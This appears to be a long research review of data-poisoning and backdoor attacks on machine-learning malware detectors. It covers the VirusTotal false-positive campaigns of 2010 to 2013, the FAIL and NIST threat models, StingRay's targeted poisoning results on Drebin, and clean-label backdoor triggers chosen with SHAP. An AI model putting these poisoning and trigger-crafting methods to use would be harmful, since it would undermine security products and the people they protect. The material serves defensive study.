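In January 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told journalists in Moscow how it had tested whether rivals copied its verdicts. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on the company's research site, Securelist, staff created 20 harmless programs and made Kaspersky's own product falsely detect ten of them. Over the next few days they re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the files Kaspersky had falsely flagged. A German computer magazine had already tried this with a single file, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

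Fourteen was the maximum number of vendors, and the typical number may have been much lower. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that at least one had merely called them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. ESET was a rival of Kaspersky Lab but was not among the 14. Kaspersky Lab accepted that aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files, probably explained some of the detections.

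ESET also cited a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. An engine that treated this compiler's output as suspicious could have flagged the test files without using Kaspersky's verdict, although ESET suspected that the experiment itself had made engines treat the output this way. The Securelist post does not report how other engines classified the ten test files that Kaspersky had not falsely flagged. If those engines had flagged only the other test files, copying would be the likely explanation.

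Still, vendors had a reason to copy each other's verdicts. Magazines often ordered cheap tests on huge collections of files. Testers who could not check every file relied partly on what other scanners had flagged, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks. In Panda Security's *Automated false positives*, another vendor called the spread of such false positives an industry-wide problem.

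Unlike most attackers, Kaspersky Lab controlled one of VirusTotal's engines. An outsider would first have to trick an engine into making a mistake. A test by Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, comes closer to the outsider's situation. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. He said seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web itself never had. The test involved only two files, and Sharov was recalling it more than three years later.

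### How independent are the engines?

Longer measurements are better evidence than a press demonstration. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, released a dataset with a year of daily VirusTotal labels for more than 14,000 files. Daily labels show when each engine changes its verdict, which a single snapshot cannot. In their main study, Zhu and colleagues found that requiring a minimum number of detections makes labels more stable if the threshold is well chosen. They also found that the verdicts of some groups of engines are strongly correlated, so a defender should not count them as independent votes.

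Correlation does not prove copying, since vendors also license each other's detection engines, and two engines may agree simply because a file is obviously malicious. The cause hardly matters to an attacker. If a defender labels a file malicious once five engines flag it, the attacker has to fool five independent engines, but only one if the other four follow its verdicts. The EMBER2024 rule counts only engines with no known business ties, which guards against shared licences but not against a vendor that quietly copies a competitor's verdicts.

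### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They traced it to hundreds of clean files that had entered Microsoft's systems a day earlier, after somebody had added fragments of antivirus detection patterns to them. In this case of label spoofing, the fragments made the files look malicious, and Microsoft's automation then wrote a signature that also matched the genuine software.

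In the slides for their talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) describe two waves of uploads to VirusTotal. The first, from 6 March to 12 April, consisted of about 300 altered clean files. The second, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and was still going on when they spoke in October. It nearly caused another false alarm. The sender uploaded both sets through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, which makes it harder to group files by submitter. Many vendors then passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. Two of the files appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing laboratory.

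The first wave caused damage with about 300 files, compared with 133,000 uploads in the hypothetical example of a 1% poisoning rate. A signature generator can act on a handful of similar files, as Polygraph did, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a fixed share of a huge training set. The incident is therefore good evidence that files from strangers can get through collection and be mislabeled, but much weaker evidence that the same number of files would noticeably change a model trained on millions.

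Batchelder and Jia interpreted the files as probes for weaknesses in Microsoft's automation and signatures, but they labelled the goals of both waves "assumed". They also searched three months of data for signs that someone had already used the technique in a real attack, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

Other companies had similar experiences. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years. The last came in early 2013, and they stopped after AVG installed special filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), chief executive of Kaspersky Lab, wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that his company had also been a victim. In late 2012 it received several dozen altered copies of the Steam, Mail.ru and QQ programs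 and stored them as malware. The false alarms began only when the real owners released updates that were similar enough to the stored files to trigger a detection. An attacker can therefore plant such files months before any damage appears.

### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Joseph Menn (2015) of Reuters quoted two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees who blamed the company for such attacks, in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*. They said that its engineers had added bad code to common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal, so that competitors would flag the clean originals. The fuller text in iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, adds that the alleged campaign ran off and on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. The former employees said the motives were market share and Eugene Kaspersky's anger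 at companies that copied his products.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and said that its only such test was the 2010 experiment, which it had made public. Reuters published a second story later that month, based on emails that Kaspersky Lab said might not be genuine. Sharov, who runs a competing company, also doubted the accusation, arguing that such an attack works only on vendors that do not analyse files themselves.

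The published evidence against Kaspersky Lab is weak. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. The 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness and resented copying, but anyone who read the coverage understood the weakness too. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Industry representatives who met privately in 2013 considered two other possibilities, a rival vendor or a powerful attacker learning how to get malware past the main products.

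Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought the industry's reliance on trust was the real problem. That is a reasonable position for a threat model. Several companies described experiencing the same kind of attack, so the capability is well established even though the attacker's identity and goal are not.

### Fake telemetry

Batchelder and Jia also looked for false telemetry from customers' machines. They monitored reports that arrived through Tor, which about one in 100,000 of Microsoft's endpoints used, and found no evidence of false reports.

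Five years later, a different Microsoft team did report an attempt. In *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Parikh, Treit and Stewart (2018) said that attackers had sent fake telemetry to poison the training data of machine-learning models, hoping the models would treat malware as benign. Of the industry reports from this period, theirs is the most directly relevant to trained detectors.

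One attack involved a digital certificate, which software publishers use to sign their programs. A new file looks safer if its certificate has a long record of harmless use. According to the slides by Parikh and colleagues, attackers generated artificial traffic to build such a record quickly. The team first noticed an unusually high share of traffic from Windows 8 machines that its models could not classify. The attackers had guessed some of the main features that the models used, including time, traffic volume and the certificate. The team built additional models with other features, and the combined models removed the fake traffic from the training data.

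This was an attempted poisoning that the defender says it stopped, though the abstract refers to "suspected" tampering. The slides do not give the number of fake reports or the effect they would have had on a model. The team had protection telemetry from more than half a billion computers, and a smaller company might not have noticed a change in the share of unclassified traffic on one version of Windows.

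Parikh's team also tested how well its combined classifier works when some of the models feeding it become useless. Adding ten classifiers that gave random answers lowered the detection rate from 96.18% to 95.85% and raised the false alarm rate from 0.875% to 0.913%. The changes are small, but random answers are an easier test than answers designed to mislead, as the attacks on Polygraph had shown.

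### Malware families and the 2020 ransomware variants

Vendors also sort malware into families, groups of programs with a common origin, so that analysts don't have to study every variant separately. Clustering algorithms help by grouping similar files without labels. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behavior in a monitored environment.

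Their attack exploits single-linkage clustering. Like Polygraph's clustering, this method merges clusters one pair at a time, but it always picks the pair whose nearest members are closest together. An attacker can therefore make it merge two families by placing a file in the gap between them, or a chain of files if the gap is too wide for one.

Biggio's team measured the damage by comparing the clusters before and after the attack:

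d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

Y is a table with one row per file and one column per cluster, and a 1 marks the cluster that a file belongs to. Y′ is the same table after the attack, without the attacker's own files. Each entry of YYᵀ is 1 if two files share a cluster and 0 if they don't. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which here is the square root of the number of entries that changed. Suppose one planted file, about 1% of the data, merges two families of 50 files each. That wrongly joins 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. Each pair appears twice in YYᵀ, so d = √5,000, or about 71.

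In the experiments, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to subvert the clustering completely. In a batch of 10,000 files, that would be 300 files, about as many as Microsoft received in the first wave of 2013. The simulated attacker only added actions to existing malware. This partly addresses the gap between feature space and problem space, because a program can often perform extra actions and still do its original job.

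The 3% figure describes a worst case, because Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the features, the algorithm, its settings and all the data. An attacker could realistically know Malheur's features, since its code is public, but not exactly which files a company will cluster. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker would more realistically have a substitute dataset from a similar source. An attacker with less knowledge would probably need more files.

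In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, now includes the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft announced with MITRE and 11 other contributing organisations in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).

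McAfee's team found that many samples of the family had reached VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was 74% to 98% similar. The team concluded that somebody had used a publicly available code-rewriting tool to produce mutated variants of one original. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors labelled them as members of the family.

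The similarities make a common origin very likely, but they are weak evidence of why the files were uploaded, and MITRE lists the actor as unknown. Someone might upload files like these to corrupt training data, to test the tool, or to check which antivirus engines still recognised the mutated code.

The evidence of harm to a model is weaker still. An early version of MITRE's entry listed "Poisoning the ML model(s)" among the attacker's steps and gave "None" as its source. In an undated edit, MITRE changed this to say the files could poison the models. The version that the contributor keithmanville (2020) added on 3 December 2020 says the variants poisoned the dataset the models use. The current entry still makes that claim but names no affected model, gives no before-and-after accuracy figures, and lists no references.

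It is unclear whether the vendors' labels were wrong. A broken copy of ransomware shares most of its code with the original, so an analyst might reasonably assign it to the same family. Training on such copies could help a model recognise other mutated variants, but it could also teach the model to associate traces of the rewriting tool with ransomware, causing false alarms on harmless programs processed with the same tool. Nobody has published a test of either possibility on the models concerned. The variants also differ from the bridging files in Biggio's attack, because files so similar to their original would probably join its cluster without affecting other families.

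### Would a real attacker bother?

Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that practitioners worried about poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues object, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, that real attackers choose easier methods than those researchers study. The incidents support this objection on technique. The people behind them copied fragments of existing signatures, guessed which features mattered or ran a ready-made tool. None of the reports describes an attacker who calculated the most damaging training points, as Biggio's team did.

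These low-effort methods were still poisoning, or attempts at it. Whether poisoning is worth the trouble depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to get a piece of malware past a detector can usually change the malware itself. In a 2019 case in ATLAS, the security company Skylight Cyber found a string that, when added to a malicious file, got it past the antivirus product Cylance. An attacker who uses such a trick doesn't need to influence any training data or wait for the vendor to retrain.

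An attacker who wants an antivirus product to block another company's printer software cannot alter the genuine program on customers' machines, so evasion does not help, and the practical option is to change what the detector has learned about the program. This may be why the best-documented incidents involve false alarms. Poisoning could also be worthwhile for building up a certificate's reputation, since one successful campaign could help every file signed with that certificate. A backdoor has the same advantage in theory, because the attacker can reuse the trigger, but none of these incidents involved one.

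### What missing reports can show

ATLAS gives a rough view of how often such cases become public. MITRE labels each case as either an incident or an exercise (a demonstration by researchers). Of the first nine entries, six are exercises and three are incidents. Only one of those incidents, the VirusTotal case, involves poisoned training data. By the end of July 2026, case numbers had reached 68. The six most recent cases are all exercises and deal with AI assistants, agent software and the distribution of AI models rather than malware detectors. Contributors choose what to submit, so the catalogue cannot show how common an attack is.

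Attackers still manipulate what people see on VirusTotal. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that a campaign spreading cryptocurrency-stealing malware had abused comments on the platform and used fake reviews elsewhere. Comments are aimed at people who look up a file, and would affect a detector only if a vendor used them as labels or features.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when victims would notice them. If a poisoned detector blocks printers on hundreds of thousands of computers, customers complain within hours. Several years without such complaints would be fair evidence that large attacks of this kind had become rare or that defences had improved. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms had already become much less of a problem, partly because vendors trusted each other's verdicts less.

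A successful backdoor would produce no such wave of complaints, because malware that gets through looks like any other missed detection. Even if a vendor found the cause, it might prefer not to publish it. Suppose ten attackers had each planted a backdoor that had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of seeing no reports would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each backdoor instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, it would be about 0.1%.

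## Specifying what the attacker knows and controls, from 2018

Microsoft's team reported in 2018 that attackers who sent the company fake telemetry had guessed some, but not all, of the features its models used. Such partial knowledge is probably common among real attackers, but researchers had no precise way to describe it.

The older vocabulary described other properties of attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe or analyse the detector. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on one chosen item to indiscriminate attacks, for which any item will do. The third axis separates availability attacks from integrity attacks, which make the detector accept an intrusion. Filling spam with dictionary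 words, for example, is an indiscriminate causative availability attack.

Barreno's team assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, which is standard practice in security. They doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much, because an attacker who understands the problem already knows some of the data. They noted that some systems kept their features secret instead, and thought this might be realistic for systems with few deployments.

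### One word for different attackers

Later papers described an attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. *Wild Patterns* (2017) defines these terms by four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, while a black-box attacker knows essentially none of them but may be able to query the detector. Gray-box covers everything in between, which is 14 different combinations even if the attacker knows each of the four either completely or not at all.

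Researchers also used the terms inconsistently. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) points to one "black-box" attacker who knew the full feature representation and another who had only the raw data. Goodfellow made the same complaint in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) and asked researchers to state exactly how much access they allow. The problem persisted in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where a gray-box attacker may know the features, the model, its parameters and the training data, and lack only knowledge of the defence, though that attacker is white-box by the definition in *Wild Patterns*.

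*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies the 2008 attack on SpamBayes as white-box, although the dictionary version of the attack required no knowledge of the victim's mail.

An imprecise threat model can also make an attack look better than it is. Suya and Hong (2023), in *SoK*, sorted black-box attacks on image classifiers by the feedback, queries and outside data available to the attacker. When they compared attacks under the same conditions, they found stronger baselines that challenged earlier state-of-the-art claims.

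### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu's team proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

| Dimension | Definition | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Features | R, the features the attacker can read | Which features could the defender keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithm | A′, the learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm? Are the training method and the parameters secret? |
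| Instances | S′, the labelled training examples the attacker has | Does the attacker know all of the training set or part of it? Is that enough to train a robust classifier? |
| Leverage | W, the features the attacker can change | Which features can the attacker modify? What side effects do the changes have? |

The first three determine how good a surrogate the attacker can build. If S′ differs too much from the defender's data, for example, the surrogate may have weak spots that the real detector lacks, and the attacker will overestimate how well the attack will work. Leverage limits what the attacker can do with this knowledge. In a malware detector, features that the attacker cannot change may cancel out the effect of the ones it can change.

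Reading and changing a feature are separate abilities. Suppose a vendor secretly counts how many machines hold a copy of each file. An attacker who has never heard of this feature can still raise the count by spreading the file.

Suciu's team then applied the scheme to nine earlier attack papers. For each dimension, they checked whether the paper stated the attacker's limits and whether its experiments tested them. Five of the nine, including the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines, left at least one assumption unstated, and none of those five mentioned that the attacker could change every feature. None of the nine both stated and tested the attacker's limits on every dimension that applied to it.

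Omitting the assumption about leverage does little harm in image research, where an attacker can usually change any pixel. The omission matters much more for software, because some changes would break the program and some features depend on things outside the file.

### StingRay

To test the scheme, Suciu's team designed StingRay, a targeted attack for an attacker with realistic limits. Let h\* be the detector trained on clean data, which classifies a target item t correctly. The attacker adds a set of crafted items to the training data so that the new detector, h, gives t the label the attacker wants. The attacker cannot alter t itself. The attack should also leave the detector's other verdicts nearly unchanged, which the team measured with the performance drop ratio:

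PDR = performance(h) / performance(h\*)

A value of 1 means no loss of performance.

StingRay's attacker cannot choose labels, so it cannot simply insert t with the wrong label. Instead, it starts from items that resemble t and already have the desired label. For example, to get a malicious app accepted, it adds a few of the app's features to each of several similar benign apps. Different copies receive different features, so together they train the detector to treat these features as a sign of harmless software. The correlated outlier attack of 2006 similarly spread features over many worm copies.

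To keep each crafted item inconspicuous, the attacker borrows only a few features for it and discards it if it affects the surrogate too much. The attacker also checks that the whole batch barely reduces the surrogate's overall performance, so that the batch is inconspicuous too. Borrowing more features gives each item a stronger effect, so the attacker needs fewer items, but the labelling source is then more likely to label each one malicious.

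The malware experiment used Drebin, a research detector for Android apps. Its dataset holds 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. An app is labeled malicious if at least two of ten antivirus engines at VirusTotal flag it. Drebin applies a linear classifier to 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests.

Suciu's team ran 1,717 attacks, each meant to get one malicious app past the detector. They allowed at most 425 crafted apps per attack, about 0.5% of the training set, and each crafted app had ten features taken from its target. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded half the time. Successful attacks used 77 crafted apps on average, or 0.09% of the 85,148 training apps, and the PDR was 0.99. Most failed attacks reached the limit on crafted apps, perhaps because their targets were too far from the boundary between the classes. The older defences didn't help, since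 RONI rejected none of the crafted apps and micromodels rejected the entire training set.

Vassilev and colleagues write that StingRay requires control of a large fraction of the training set. That may fit the StingRay image experiment, which used training batches in which an eighth, half or all of the images were crafted, but it does not fit the Android experiment.

### Would the crafted apps get the right label?

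The 50% success rate comes from an experiment in feature space, where the attacker could add any of the target's features. Suciu's team also tried to build 25,482 real apps for 549 targets, changing only the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components. The process failed to produce a valid app in 5,850 cases, and the team submitted the other 19,632 apps to VirusTotal.

The team reports that 10,536 of 11,847 crafted apps (89%) kept their benign label. This excludes another 7,785 apps that VirusTotal labeled malicious, although the originals were labeled benign in Drebin's older data. The team thought that antivirus products had probably begun to detect those originals in the meantime.

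Excluding the 7,785 is reasonable if the attacker checks its starting material first, which anyone can do on VirusTotal. But StingRay's attacker does not consult the labelling source and releases everything it makes, so the better figure for that attacker is 10,536 out of 19,632, or 54%. Either way, the test used real files and a real labelling source, so it is good evidence that an outsider can get correct-looking labels on many crafted apps. The team did not test whether a vendor would then collect the apps.

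### The effect of knowing less

The next experiments weakened the attacker. In the table, "expected" is the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate, and "actual" is the share that worked on both the surrogate and the real detector, because the attacker would launch only attacks that had worked on the surrogate.

| Attacker's position | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and leverage | 50% | 50% |
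| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Trains the surrogate with a different algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Knows the algorithm but not its settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| Has none of the training set but 43,865 similar apps | 36% | 29% |
| Has none of the training set but 8,514 similar apps | 53% | 21% |
| Can change only the manifest's features | 32% | 32% |
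| Can change only the manifest's features and has 10% of the training set | 49% | 16% |

Hiding features protected Drebin by far the most, and it also misled the attacker. When the attacker knew only 20% of the features, the surrogate model predicted that 79% of the attacks would succeed, but only about 4% of those predicted successes were real. When the attacker knew the features but not the algorithm's settings, the surrogate was much more reliable, and about 90% of its predicted successes were real. This suggests that vendors gain more from keeping features secret than from keeping the algorithm secret.

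The row for manifest changes is more realistic than the one for full leverage, because those are the changes the team made to working apps. They involve about 40% of the features, and limiting the attacker to them cut the success rate from 50% to 32%.

For this comparison, the team left out the step that discards conspicuous items, so a defence that looked for such items might do better than the table suggests. The numbers may also differ for a vendor whose secret features matter more, or less, to its model than the ones hidden in this test.

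Hiding features did not protect the image classifier in the same way. StingRay's success rate was 70% with full knowledge, and 63% or 71% when the attacker could not see the outer part of each picture. The team attributes this to the edges of a picture containing little information about the object in it. Hiding features apparently helps only if the detector relies on them. In the team's test of an evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, hiding the edges cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 7% or less.

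Leverage mattered a great deal in two other systems. One predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from Twitter posts. An attacker can write posts but cannot change the official flaw databases, and StingRay succeeded only 6% of the time. The other predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of malicious internet addresses. Suciu's team tested an attacker who had compromised a single blacklist and another who had broken into a few organisations and could damage their reputation on every blacklist. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in the one with less leverage, presumably the single blacklist. The team suggests drawing features from uncorrelated sources, so that an attacker who controls one source can change only some of them.

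### FAIL applied to an invented vendor

In Suciu's slides for *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, the attacker on Drebin has full instance knowledge because the dataset is public. An attacker on a commercial detector would usually know less about the training data, because vendors rarely publish it.

Suppose a vendor trains a detector on files from a public feed and from its customers' machines. It computes 60% of the detector's features from the file, using a published format. The other 40% are secret reputation features, such as the number of customers who have the file and the record of the certificate that signed it. The attacker has collected files from the feed that happen to make up 10% of the training set.

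| Dimension | Attacker's position | Nearest result on Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Knows the published 60% | 12% |
| Algorithm | Can guess the type from the vendor's talks and papers, but not the settings | 35% |
| Instances | Has 10% of the training set and no customer data | 27% |
| Leverage | Can change the file, but can influence its reputation only indirectly | 32% |

These four limits apply at the same time, but Suciu's team did not test them all together. A rough estimate can treat each as an independent reduction from the 50% baseline. The table of experiments allows one check of this method, using two of the limits. Having 10% of the data reduced the success rate to 27%, and limited leverage reduced it to 32%. Multiplying the two reductions gives 0.50 × (0.27/0.50) × (0.32/0.50), or 17%, compared with a measured rate of 16% for the combination.

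For all four limits, the same method gives a success rate of 0.50 × (0.12/0.50) × (0.35/0.50) × (0.27/0.50) × (0.32/0.50), or about 3%. One close match on one detector is weak evidence for this method, and the vendor's model may behave differently from Drebin. Still, a success rate of a few percent would make StingRay a poor choice for an attacker who has to protect one particular program. A criminal group with 40 programs might expect to get one through, if it could produce 40 batches of crafted files.

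The estimate depends most on the reputation features staying secret. If the attacker guessed them all, the same calculation would give 12% instead of 3%. Some are easy to guess, such as a file's popularity, which is an obvious thing for an antivirus company to count. Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker from changing a feature, as Suciu's team points out. Microsoft's attackers, for example, tried to fake a good record for a certificate. A vendor that relies on reputation therefore also needs to make it hard to fake.

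### What FAIL leaves out

Suppose one version of this vendor collects every file in the public feed, copies VirusTotal's verdicts and filters nothing. Another samples 1% of the feed and filters out half of the crafted files it collects. The attacker's knowledge and leverage are the same in both cases, so the FAIL descriptions are identical.

If the attack needs 77 crafted files in the training set and 89% get the desired label, the attacker has to upload about 87 files to reach the first vendor (77 / 0.89). Reaching the second takes about 17,300 (77 / (0.01 × 0.89 × 0.50)), or 200 times as many. That is still far below the 133,000 uploads in the earlier example of a 1% poisoning rate, because StingRay targets a single item. But 77 was the average for an attacker with full knowledge of a fairly small research detector, and the team did not test how the number grows with the size of the training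 set.

Suciu's team considered this stage. They note that a defender may filter out some crafted items, so StingRay makes more than it needs. But FAIL's four dimensions do not include the chance that crafted items will be collected, so researchers can answer every FAIL question without estimating it.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) specifies the attacker's knowledge precisely. The attacker knows 10% of the malware and 10% of the benign files in the initial training set, builds surrogates from them and cannot cause wrong labels. The defender examines new files that look unlike its old data by hand, then retrains on them. The experiments make the very generous assumption that every file added this way comes from the attacker. The paper states that this is done to isolate the effect of poisoning, so the results show what the attack could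 do in the case most favourable to the attacker.

Dolejš and colleagues put collection into the formula for the training set. If D_T is the defender's own data and Γ is the function that labels or rejects (⊥) each incoming file x, the new training set is

D′_T = D_T ∪ {(x, Γ(x)) : x ∈ D_I ∪ D_P, Γ(x) ≠ ⊥}

Here D_I is the ordinary incoming data and D_P is the attacker's. Every crafted file has to pass Γ, which also assigns its label. The formula covers only files that have already reached the defender, so the chance that a vendor picks a given upload from a public feed needs a separate estimate.

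FAIL also does not describe an attacker's influence over the labelling source. The attacker described by Yang and colleagues knows nothing about the defender's features, algorithm or training data, so it would look very weak on the first three dimensions. But it can submit altered files to the antivirus engines, see the verdicts and keep the files that the engines get wrong. Leverage does not capture this ability, because two attackers who can change the same features may differ in how well they can get a wrong verdict from the engines.

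More broadly, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that threat models in this field describe the attacker's relationship to the model, although the model is only one component of a larger system. In an intrusion detection system, for example, traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the model.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) offers one somewhat broader alternative for intrusion detectors. It keeps training data, features and the model, and adds whether the attacker gets feedback from the detector and whether the attacker changes real traffic or only feature values. The second addition would have made clear that StingRay's 50% success rate on Drebin came from changing only feature values. Neither addition covers how data is collected or labelled.

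### NIST's list of capabilities

The NIST taxonomy separates what attackers can do from what they know. It keeps the white-box, gray-box and black-box categories for knowledge and cites FAIL as a way to classify the gray-box cases. It lists six capabilities to describe control. The last column below applies them to an attacker who can upload files to a public platform and later release malware, but has no access to the vendor's systems.

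| NIST capability | Nearest part of FAIL | Public uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control: inserting or changing some training examples | None; StingRay assumes it | Only if the vendor collects the files |
| Model control: changing the model's parameters, for example through false updates in federated learning | None | No |
| Testing data control: changing items that the finished detector will see | Leverage, for evasion attacks | Yes, for its own malware |
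| Label limit: no control over training labels | None; StingRay assumes it | Applies |
| Source code control: changing the training code or a library it uses | None | No |
| Query access: sending items to the model and seeing the output | None; FAIL treats the number of queries as a budget | Perhaps, if it can buy the product |

The NIST list is broader than FAIL, which doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the training code. But FAIL describes the data in more detail. NIST's scheme records only whether an attacker has training data control, while FAIL's leverage dimension records which features the attacker can change. For a detector that uses reputation data, that detail could determine whether the attack works.

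The label limit is an odd capability to list because it describes something the attacker cannot do, but it does bring labels into the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning realistic and give the example of uploads to malware platforms.

But the distinction is only between attackers who control labels and attackers who do not. The person who uploaded altered printer software in 2013 fits neither description, because they could not set a label but could make a wrong one likely. Query access does not cover this case either, because it means queries to the model under attack. Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal and reads the verdicts is querying the source of the labels, and can do so without querying the vendor's detector.

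## Correctly labelled files that plant a backdoor, 2020 to 2023

An attacker using StingRay has to prepare a new batch of crafted files for each program they want to hide. With a backdoor, they could add the same trigger to any malware they release later. Researchers had been planting backdoors in image-recognition models since 2017. In 2020, Severi and colleagues tested whether someone who can only upload files could plant one in a malware detector.

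### Why the attacker has to accept honest labels

The usual threat model came from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on image recognition. It covers customers who hire an outside company to train a model and can only check the result on test images, and customers who download a finished model and adapt it. In both cases, the attacker runs the original training and can label the images however they like. For example, they could add a yellow square to photographs of dogs and label them as cats, which would teach the model that a yellow square means "cat".

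Severi and colleagues argue that this threat model is hard to apply to the security industry. Security companies are wary of the risks, so they train their own models or rent hardware while keeping control of the training software. They do accept files from strangers, but the uploader does not choose the labels, so the team calls the clean-label approach "a de-facto necessity". Two of the four authors worked on the study while at FireEye, a security company with its own machine-learning detector. This makes their account of the industry somewhat more credible, although they do not describe FireEye's training data.

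The argument depends on the assumption that attackers cannot influence the engines. Whoever altered the printer files in 2013 did influence them, and researchers have challenged the assumption more directly since 2025. Assuming clean labels is still a sensible starting point for a defender, because an attacker who can also influence labels has more options.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. When a photograph of a dog with a yellow square added is labelled "cat", the square is the only feature that fits the label. But the rest of a harmless program already fits the label "benign", so the model may learn nothing from a trigger added to it. The attacker therefore has to choose the trigger carefully.

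### How importance scores guide the choice

For a detector that works on lists of numbers, a trigger is a set of features with fixed values, such as a certain file size together with a certain number of web addresses. Severi's team chose both with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's output. SHAP divides the output for a file x among its M features:

logit(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is a baseline and every other φ is one feature's contribution. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards malicious and a negative one towards benign. The model's probability that the file is malicious is p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). For example, with a baseline of 0, a contribution of −0.4 from the file's size and +1.5 from everything else, the logit is 1.1 and p is 75%.

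Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the model relies on that feature. The attacker builds the trigger from influential features because altering them can change the model's verdict. The attacker must then choose values for these features, and the team tried two ways of doing so.

In an independent trigger, the attacker picks each value separately, favouring values that are rare or that give the model little evidence either way. Few ordinary files contradict such a trigger, so a small number of poisoned files can determine what the model learns about it. But the values look strange together, and once three or four features were set, the combination usually matched no real file in the dataset.

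In a combined trigger, the attacker picks values that already occur together in harmless programs. Triggers built this way, with up to 32 features, still matched hundreds or thousands of real files. These triggers are much harder to spot, and their values are more likely to be compatible in a working program.

### Five attackers

The team used the original EMBER dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files, half of them benign. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker supplies 6,000 benign files that contain the trigger. The team attacked two detectors, a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software and a neural network called EmberNN.

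The attacker wants accuracy on ordinary files to stay the same, or the vendor will notice, and accuracy on triggered malware to fall as low as possible. Accuracy on triggered malware is the share of malicious files that the poisoned detector still catches once they carry the trigger. It starts at 100% because the team counted only malware that the clean detector had recognised.

An attacker with no restrictions reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 2.8%, using a trigger of eight features out of 2,351 and a 1% poisoning rate. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the false alarm rate rose from about 1.12% to 1.16%. Even 1,500 poisoned files, a rate of 0.25%, reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 31%.

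The team defined five attackers and also combined some of the attackers' limits. The table shows results against LightGBM at a 1% poisoning rate. The first three rows use triggers of 16 features, and the other rows use triggers drawn from the 17 features that the team could change in real files.

| Attacker | What it knows or can do | Accuracy on triggered malware | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
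| Unrestricted | Knows the model and all the data, can change any feature | 0.02% | 99.98 |
| Limited data | Has 20% of the training data | about 4% | about 96 |
| Transfer | Cannot access the model, uses EmberNN as a surrogate | about 18% | about 82 |
| Constrained | Can change only 17 features | 55.8% | 44.2 |
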